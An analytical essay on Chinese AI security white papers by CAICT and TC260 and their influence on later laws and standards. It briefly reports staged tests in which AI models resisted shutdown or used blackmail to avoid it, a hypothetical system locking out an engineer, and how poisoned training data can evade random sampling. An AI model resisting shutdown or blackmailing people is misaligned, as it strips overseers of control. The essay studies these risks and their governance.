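Huawei's *AI安全白皮书* (AI security white paper) set the narrower aim of keeping models and data intact and confidential, so that attackers cannot easily change a system's judgements or extract its data. This covers poisoning, adversarial examples and stolen models, but not biased hiring, where the software may be working as its owner intended and leaking nothing.

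CAICT's list is much wider. It includes companies that hoard data and leave start-ups with nothing to train on. It also includes the CLOUD Act of March 2018, which lets American law enforcement demand data that companies operating in the United States store abroad, and which CAICT saw as a threat to China's "network sovereignty". These issues resemble poisoning only in that they involve data, and since nearly every modern AI system runs on data, that criterion excludes very little. CAICT did say that it would concentrate on risks specific to AI, but it then listed large leaks at the courier SF Express and the hotel chains Huazhu and Marriott without describing any role for AI in them.

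The 2019 paper's list of eleven risks omits mass unemployment, which CAICT had counted as a security risk in 2018. It also omits the data-centre system that locks out an engineer because its makers gave it the wrong goal, since that system's data may be sound.

Putting so much under one heading also hides conflicts between the items. The remedy for a data monopoly, making companies share more data, conflicts with the usual remedy for over-collection or unlawful export, which is to make them collect and pass on less. A regulator responsible for "data security" in CAICT's sense would have to choose between these remedies without guidance from the definition.

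### Four stages of protection

CAICT divided data protection into four stages and identified a use for AI in each. The stages drew on two frameworks from May 2018, one by the consultancy Gartner and one Chinese.

The work starts with setting policy, where AI would sift logs and alarms too numerous for managers to read. CAICT's example was Deep Governor, a system meant to help governments make decisions using more than 50 models of social and economic development. It has little obvious connection with protecting data. The next step is managing data as an asset, where AI sorts records by subject and sensitivity and looks for errors. AI then protects data in use by masking personal details, spotting malware and intrusions, tracing where sensitive records go and assessing the risks. One example was a phone app from Berkeley that finds nude photos, locks them behind a password and deletes them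 from the album and the cloud.

The last stage, incident handling, covers fraud, the black market in data and "harmful information", so it extends data security to the control of online content. Baidu reported dealing with 14.54 billion harmful items in the first half of 2018, about half of them pornographic. CAICT also promoted its own detector for pornographic, violent and terrorist material, which it called a preliminary success. It said the detector was more than 97% accurate, an improvement of 17% on traditional methods, and 110 times as fast.

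CAICT did not describe the test set, define accuracy or give a false-positive rate, the share of lawful posts that the detector wrongly flags. The false-positive rate matters most when illegal posts are rare. If 1,000 posts in a million were illegal and the detector classified 97% of both illegal and lawful posts correctly, it would catch 970 illegal posts but also flag almost 30,000 lawful ones. A detector that flagged nothing would be right 99.9% of the time. CAICT also repeated a figure of 99.995% for the British Home Office's tool against terrorist propaganda without giving this information.

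Some of these tools also depend on the profiling that CAICT had listed as a danger. Alibaba's rumour detector analyses user profiles, and under the heading of data protection CAICT praised a commercial platform that predicts what customers will do. CAICT did not explain how such profiling differs from the misuse of data.

The 2019 paper was more cautious about what AI could do against skilled hackers. Some attacks are made for a single target and succeed only once, so they never produce enough examples to train a model. CAICT wrote that traditional methods still worked very well against these attacks. It also conceded that AI was improving separate tasks but was a long way from providing a complete system of protection.

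### An admission and seven recommendations

When CAICT compared China's strategy with those of other countries, it admitted that China had concentrated on using AI for security work, while research and tools to protect AI from its own data risks lagged behind. The 2019 paper has the same imbalance, with a chapter of about ten pages on applications and little more than two pages on the four risks in which AI is the target.

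The seven recommendations partly correct this. The first was to advance development and security together. Government and industry would open up their data and trade it in regulated markets, which CAICT expected to ease the problems of bias and ownership. More data could reduce bias where a group is missing from the training set, but not where the records are complete and reflect past discrimination. Each new exchange of data also creates another chance for a leak.

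Next, CAICT recommended a campaign to teach the public, especially young people, the ethical principles that Chinese companies and official bodies had recently published. Besides the two statutes it wanted from the legislature, it asked for clear legal responsibilities at each stage of an AI system's life and a way for injured people to seek redress. For supervision, it recommended online and on-site inspections and a testing platform like the one it had proposed in 2018. Its priorities for standards were security assessments, data protection on AI platforms and the privacy of people in self-driving cars.

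The sixth recommendation, on technology, addresses the admission most directly. CAICT called for research into how the risks arise and how to defend against them, for a Chinese open-source framework with built-in data protection, and for three techniques that reduce exposure. Small-sample learning needs less data. Federated learning trains a model on users' own devices, so the raw data never leaves them. Differential privacy adds a controlled amount of noise, so that the finished model would be nearly the same whether or not it had trained on any one person's record. Shokri and colleagues, whose study CAICT cited, had pointed out that differential privacy protects against membership inference by design but makes the model somewhat less accurate. CAICT's recommendation of this technique fits their study better than its description of the risk did.

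The seventh, on training specialists and recruiting teams abroad, largely repeated the 2018 paper. None of the seven mentions cross-border transfer, although CAICT had called it a threat to national security. Perhaps CAICT saw no need to, because draft rules on sending personal information abroad had just gone out for public comment.

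## How far later Chinese laws and standards followed the papers

Many later Chinese rules on AI look like something CAICT asked for in its two white papers. The rules may only resemble the papers, may derive from them, or may exist because of them, and each claim needs different evidence. Comparing the texts is enough to show resemblance, such as a shared list of dangers. Showing that a rule derives from a paper requires a link, such as a shared author, a citation, a drafting role or wording too unusual to be a coincidence. Causation is the hardest to show, because the paper must have come before the decision, the decision-makers must have used it, and they must have been likely to decide differently without it.

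### The standards of 2019

In August 2019, CAICT surveyed standards relevant to AI security and found that most, both Chinese and foreign, were still in preparation. TC260 was working on standards covering fingerprints, irises, smartphones and personal information. CESI was leading a study of how AI security standards should fit together and drafting a guide to algorithm security. The China Communications Standards Association (CCSA), an industry body, was writing data security requirements for AI platforms.

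Some of CAICT's recommendations asked for work that others had already begun. One of its three priorities for new standards was data protection on AI platforms, and CCSA was already drafting a standard on that. Another was the privacy of people in self-driving cars, and a national standard on vehicle data followed in 2022. *人工智能安全标准化白皮书(2023版)*, a TC260 white paper (姚, 上官 and colleagues, 2023), linked that standard to the government's provisional rules on car data. Those rules are a more direct cause than a paper from three years earlier. The third priority, security assessment, took longer. In May 2023 TC260 was still preparing to issue China's first national standard on AI security, a method for assessing machine-learning algorithms.

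TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) is the early document most similar to CAICT's papers. It is dated October 2019, and TC260 formally released it on 27 December, according to SESEC (2020), a European project that follows Chinese standards. It lists similar dangers: poisoned data, adversarial examples, flawed software frameworks, face-swapping, lost jobs and military threats. Like CAICT's 2019 paper, it cites the SenseNets leak, but it adds that the leak happened because the company had left a database without a password.

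TC260 also differed from CAICT's papers. It concentrated on the security of AI itself and left the use of AI for security work largely to an appendix of company examples. It discussed "emergence", complex behaviour that arises from simple rules, mainly to explain why algorithms are black boxes. It also noted that algorithms can learn and evolve without a programmer's intervention, and warned that systems that keep learning after release may become hard to predict. It did not describe machines that might resist their operators.

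There is only weak evidence that TC260's document drew on CAICT's papers. It lists 29 institutions as authors, starting with CESI, and CAICT is not among them. The only CAICT publication in its 18 references is a white paper on industrial applications of AI. Much of its material came from a research project that TC260 set up in 2018, the year CAICT's first paper came out. CAICT staff may still have contributed informally, since they sat on TC260 working groups.

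TC260's wording resembles CAICT's in two places. TC260 wrote that AI could be used to build "new types of military strike forces", almost the phrase that Kania had quoted from CAICT's 2018 paper. It also repeated CAICT's doubtful claim that an attacker can use a model's public interface to recover data from both its training and its operation. TC260 cited a book on adversarial examples published in June 2019, two months before CAICT's second paper, and both teams may have taken the claim from that book or from something older. This shared mistake is therefore weaker evidence of copying than shared mistakes often are. The military phrase has no such footnote, so it is better evidence that someone at TC260 had read CAICT, although it could also have come from a common source.

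A clearer case of descent leads from TC260's own paper to the national guidelines for AI standards, available in English as CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2021). Five government bodies issued the guidelines in 2020. TC260 had proposed six groups of security standards:

- fundamentals
- data, algorithms and models
- technologies and systems
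- management and services
- testing and evaluation
- products and applications

*人工智能安全框架(2020 年)* (魏, 魏 and colleagues, 2020) listed the same six groups in the same order when it summarised the guidelines. Such a close match is hard to explain by chance, so the guidelines were probably based on TC260's paper or an earlier draft of it. CAICT's six risk categories of 2018 have no comparable match in the guidelines.

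### CAICT's framework of 2020

The *人工智能安全框架* (AI Security Framework) was the next major work on the subject from CAICT's security institute. The institute wrote it under the guidance of MIIT's cybersecurity bureau, together with Baidu, Tencent, 360, the start-up RealAI and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Because the same institute led the work, the framework very likely drew on the white papers to some extent. But it may also have resulted from the ministry's direct involvement.

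魏 and colleagues narrowed the subject to faults that arise in AI infrastructure and development, and the loss of control that can follow when a system is in use. They left deliberate misuse mainly to laws and regulators. They also added a risk that had no clear place in the 2018 categories. A designer may give an algorithm the wrong objective function, the formula for what it should achieve, and the algorithm may then harm its surroundings while carrying out its task. The data-centre system that locks out an engineer would fit this description.

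The white papers' remedy was less developed. They called for every system to remain under a human operator's control at all times, and suggested that a self-driving car should hand control back to the driver in dangerous situations. That helps if the software has failed, but not if the system can prevent a human from overriding it.

魏 and colleagues adapted the framework's five levels of protection from a "sliding scale" for network security that the security analyst Robert M. Lee published in 2015. A company first designs its system securely, then adds fixed defences, has specialists watch for attacks and respond, gathers intelligence about threats, and, at the highest level, takes legal action against attackers. The team argued that existing network security frameworks did not suit AI, but still used one as its model. It also admitted that technology at the time could support only the first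 two levels.

This framework and TC260's 2019 white paper may share an author. Both list a Wang Haitang, but the English translation of TC260's paper gives the name without Chinese characters, so these could be different people. Even if they are the same person, that would not show that Wang worked on CAICT's earlier white papers.

### Laws that were already on their way

CAICT asked for a Personal Information Protection Law in 2018, and for that law and a Data Security Law in 2019. China passed both in 2021, but the state already intended to pass them when CAICT's first white paper appeared online. The legislature's five-year plan had listed both laws days earlier, in early September 2018. In 2019 CAICT described them as in preparation, and by December 2020 complete drafts were before the legislature's standing committee. CAICT's staff may have influenced particular clauses, but the two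 white papers are not evidence of that.

The timing fits better for the rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", the official term for technology that generates or alters media, including deepfakes. In 2019 CAICT wanted legislation on over-collection, bias, the misuse of data and deepfakes. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued rules on recommendation algorithms in December 2021 and on deep synthesis in November 2022. CAICT had warned of illegal content, violations of users' rights and the manipulation of public opinion, the three problems that 姚 and colleagues say the regulator was responding to.

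The resemblance is strong, but regulators had started regulating algorithms before CAICT made its request. The E-Commerce Law, in force since January 2019, already covered algorithms that choose advertisements, as 魏 and colleagues pointed out. By the end of 2020, other rules required security assessments and conspicuous labels when online audio and video services used deep learning. The scandals CAICT described, such as Didi's pricing, were public knowledge, so regulators did not need a white paper to learn that customers were angry.

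CAICT also wanted laws on AI itself, and the legislature said in 2019 that it was studying such laws. In January 2026 CAICT described a system of narrower controls, in which companies register their algorithms and undergo security assessments, and the authorities run special enforcement campaigns. The regulator had also drafted rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect that month, has an article on AI. Putting AI into a law about networks suits CAICT's approach, but its 2019 recommendations did not include amending that law.

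### Training data: one word, two worries

In 2019 CAICT used "contamination" (污染) to mean the deliberate poisoning of training data. It treated unrepresentative data separately, as a source of bias, and harmful content mainly as something for AI to find and remove.

Chatbots made the contents of training data a concern for censors as well as engineers, because a model that writes text can repeat what it has learned. 姚 and colleagues explained that developers teach a model their preferred answers to sensitive questions by adding examples and rewarding it for similar replies. Since people in different countries disagree about politics and ethics, a model trained to give answers acceptable elsewhere could threaten what TC260 called China's online "ideological security".

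The same 2023 TC260 white paper called for standards on the training data of generative AI and on the work of the people who label it. In 2024 TC260 issued a technical document, TC260-003, with rules on the content of training data and on checking it by sampling. Three national standards followed in 2025: GB/T 45654 on the basic security of generative AI services, GB/T 45652 on training data and GB/T 45674 on labelling. The last two cover subjects named in the 2023 paper, which suggests that they came from TC260's own programme. CAICT was not among the 20 organisations that wrote that paper.

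Random sampling works well for finding common kinds of unwanted content, but it is likely to miss a small, deliberate attack. Suppose a company collects 100 million documents, 5% of which are pornographic, and an inspector reads 4,000 chosen at random. The inspector should find about 200 pornographic documents. If an attacker has also added 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the sample has only about a 1% chance of including any of them. Even then, the inspector may pass a poisoned document, because gibberish after an odd phrase breaks no content rule.

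TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) put "improper content and poisoning in training data" under one heading. This is practical because a company has to examine the same data for both. But the shared heading makes the framework look closer to the 2019 white paper than it is. The concern about attackers carried over from 2019, while the newer concern about content came from the older field of information security and became more important with chatbots.

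In 2026 CAICT also used "contaminated" more broadly, to describe data containing bias, private details or false knowledge as well as malicious backdoors. It cited a Tsinghua University study that put the contamination rate of the Chinese vocabulary in OpenAI's GPT models at 46.6%. The vocabulary is the list of text fragments from which a model builds its sentences, and harmful fragments can enter it without an attacker. CAICT complained too that companies' ordinary data security rules often failed to cover where training data came from and how it was cleaned. The 2019 paper had listed contaminated training data as the first of its eleven risks, but evidently that had not resolved the problem in practice.

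### From six categories to loss of control

TC260's 2024 framework kept nearly everything in CAICT's 2018 scheme but regrouped the risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its use. The table sorts the 2024 risks under CAICT's original categories.

| CAICT's 2018 category | TC260 in 2019 | TC260 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Network security | Flawed frameworks, chips and interfaces | Backdoors, attacks on computing infrastructure, foreign supply cut-offs, AI-run cyberattacks |
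| Data security | Over-collection, poisoning, poor labelling, leaks | Illegal collection, improper content, poisoning, poor labelling, leaks |
| Algorithm security | Fragile, biased or opaque models | The same, plus fluent but false answers |
| Information security | Hidden spread of "bad information", face-swapping | Illegal or false output, information cocoons |
| Societal security | Lost jobs, dependence on companion robots, injury | Crime, discrimination, upheaval in work and education |
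| National security | AI weapons, swaying public opinion, leaked state data | Help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons; "cognitive warfare" |
| No clear category | Systems that learn after release and become unpredictable | AI that escapes human control |

TC260's concern about foreign supply cut-offs in its 2024 framework corresponds directly to CAICT's "stranglehold" problem, and "information cocoons" appear in both the framework and CAICT's 2019 paper. But both ideas circulated widely in China, so the overlap is poor evidence that TC260 took them from CAICT.

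The largest addition, in the last row, is TC260's warning that future AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people. This danger could arise without the immature technology or malicious people in CAICT's 2018 definition. The Shanghai initiative had already mentioned self-replication, so the idea was not new in China.

TC260 proposed only limited technical remedies for loss of control. It classed loss of control as an ethical risk, and it addressed ethical risks by filtering data and checking outputs for discrimination, and by giving AI in important sectors strong emergency controls. Version 2.0, issued in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

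CAICT now treats the problem as a present concern. Its 2026 report described tests in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. In another test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid shutdown 84% of the time. The situations were staged, so these rates do not measure how often the models would do this in ordinary use.

CAICT's remedies have also become more specific. CAICT proposed no test of an AI system's goals in 2018, but in 2026 it described tests that make it hard for a model to detect whether it is being trained, assessed or used, so that it cannot behave well only during assessment. Other methods it described were disguising a test as a routine task and monitoring a model's reasoning as well as its answers. Most of these methods came from Western companies and researchers, whom CAICT cited by name.

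### Would TC260 have done the same without CAICT?

A cybersecurity committee could have written most of these texts without CAICT's papers. Security specialists usually ask which parts of a system an attacker can reach and whether an attack would expose information, alter it or make it unavailable. With AI, this means examining the data, the model and the software around it. TC260 analysed attacks on AI this way in 2019, and took some of its concepts from a draft international report on trustworthy AI.

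This habit of thought does not explain why a cybersecurity committee would discuss jobs or public opinion, but the Party and the government had already raised those wider concerns. The 2017 plan called for studies of AI's effect on national security, and both TC260 and CAICT drew on the Politburo session of October 2018. In 2023 姚 and colleagues cited the Party's "holistic" view of national security, which covers much more than military and territorial security.

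TC260 said it wrote its 2024 framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the government had announced in October 2023. SESEC's *Landscape of AI Security Standards in China* (2025) reports the same purpose. In early 2025, according to SESEC (2025), TC260 published a draft plan that matched future standards to the risks in the framework. TC260's stated purpose may leave out informal influences, but it is direct evidence of what led to the framework. There is no comparable evidence for the influence of CAICT's papers.

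The case for CAICT's influence is strongest in testing. Both white papers recommended a platform for assessing AI products, and the 2019 paper suggested that an industry association or independent laboratory run it. An industry alliance that CAICT works through later launched safety tests for AI models that cover content, data security and ethics. CAICT also drafted voluntary safety commitments, which 22 companies had signed by January 2026, and was leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risks.

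CAICT carried out its own recommendation when it built these tests, so they probably derive from the papers. It remains uncertain whether the papers caused CAICT to build them, because it sells testing services and had reason to build such tests anyway. In the preface to its 2026 report, CAICT named four earlier publications as the basis of its work, but neither white paper was among them, and the oldest was from 2021.
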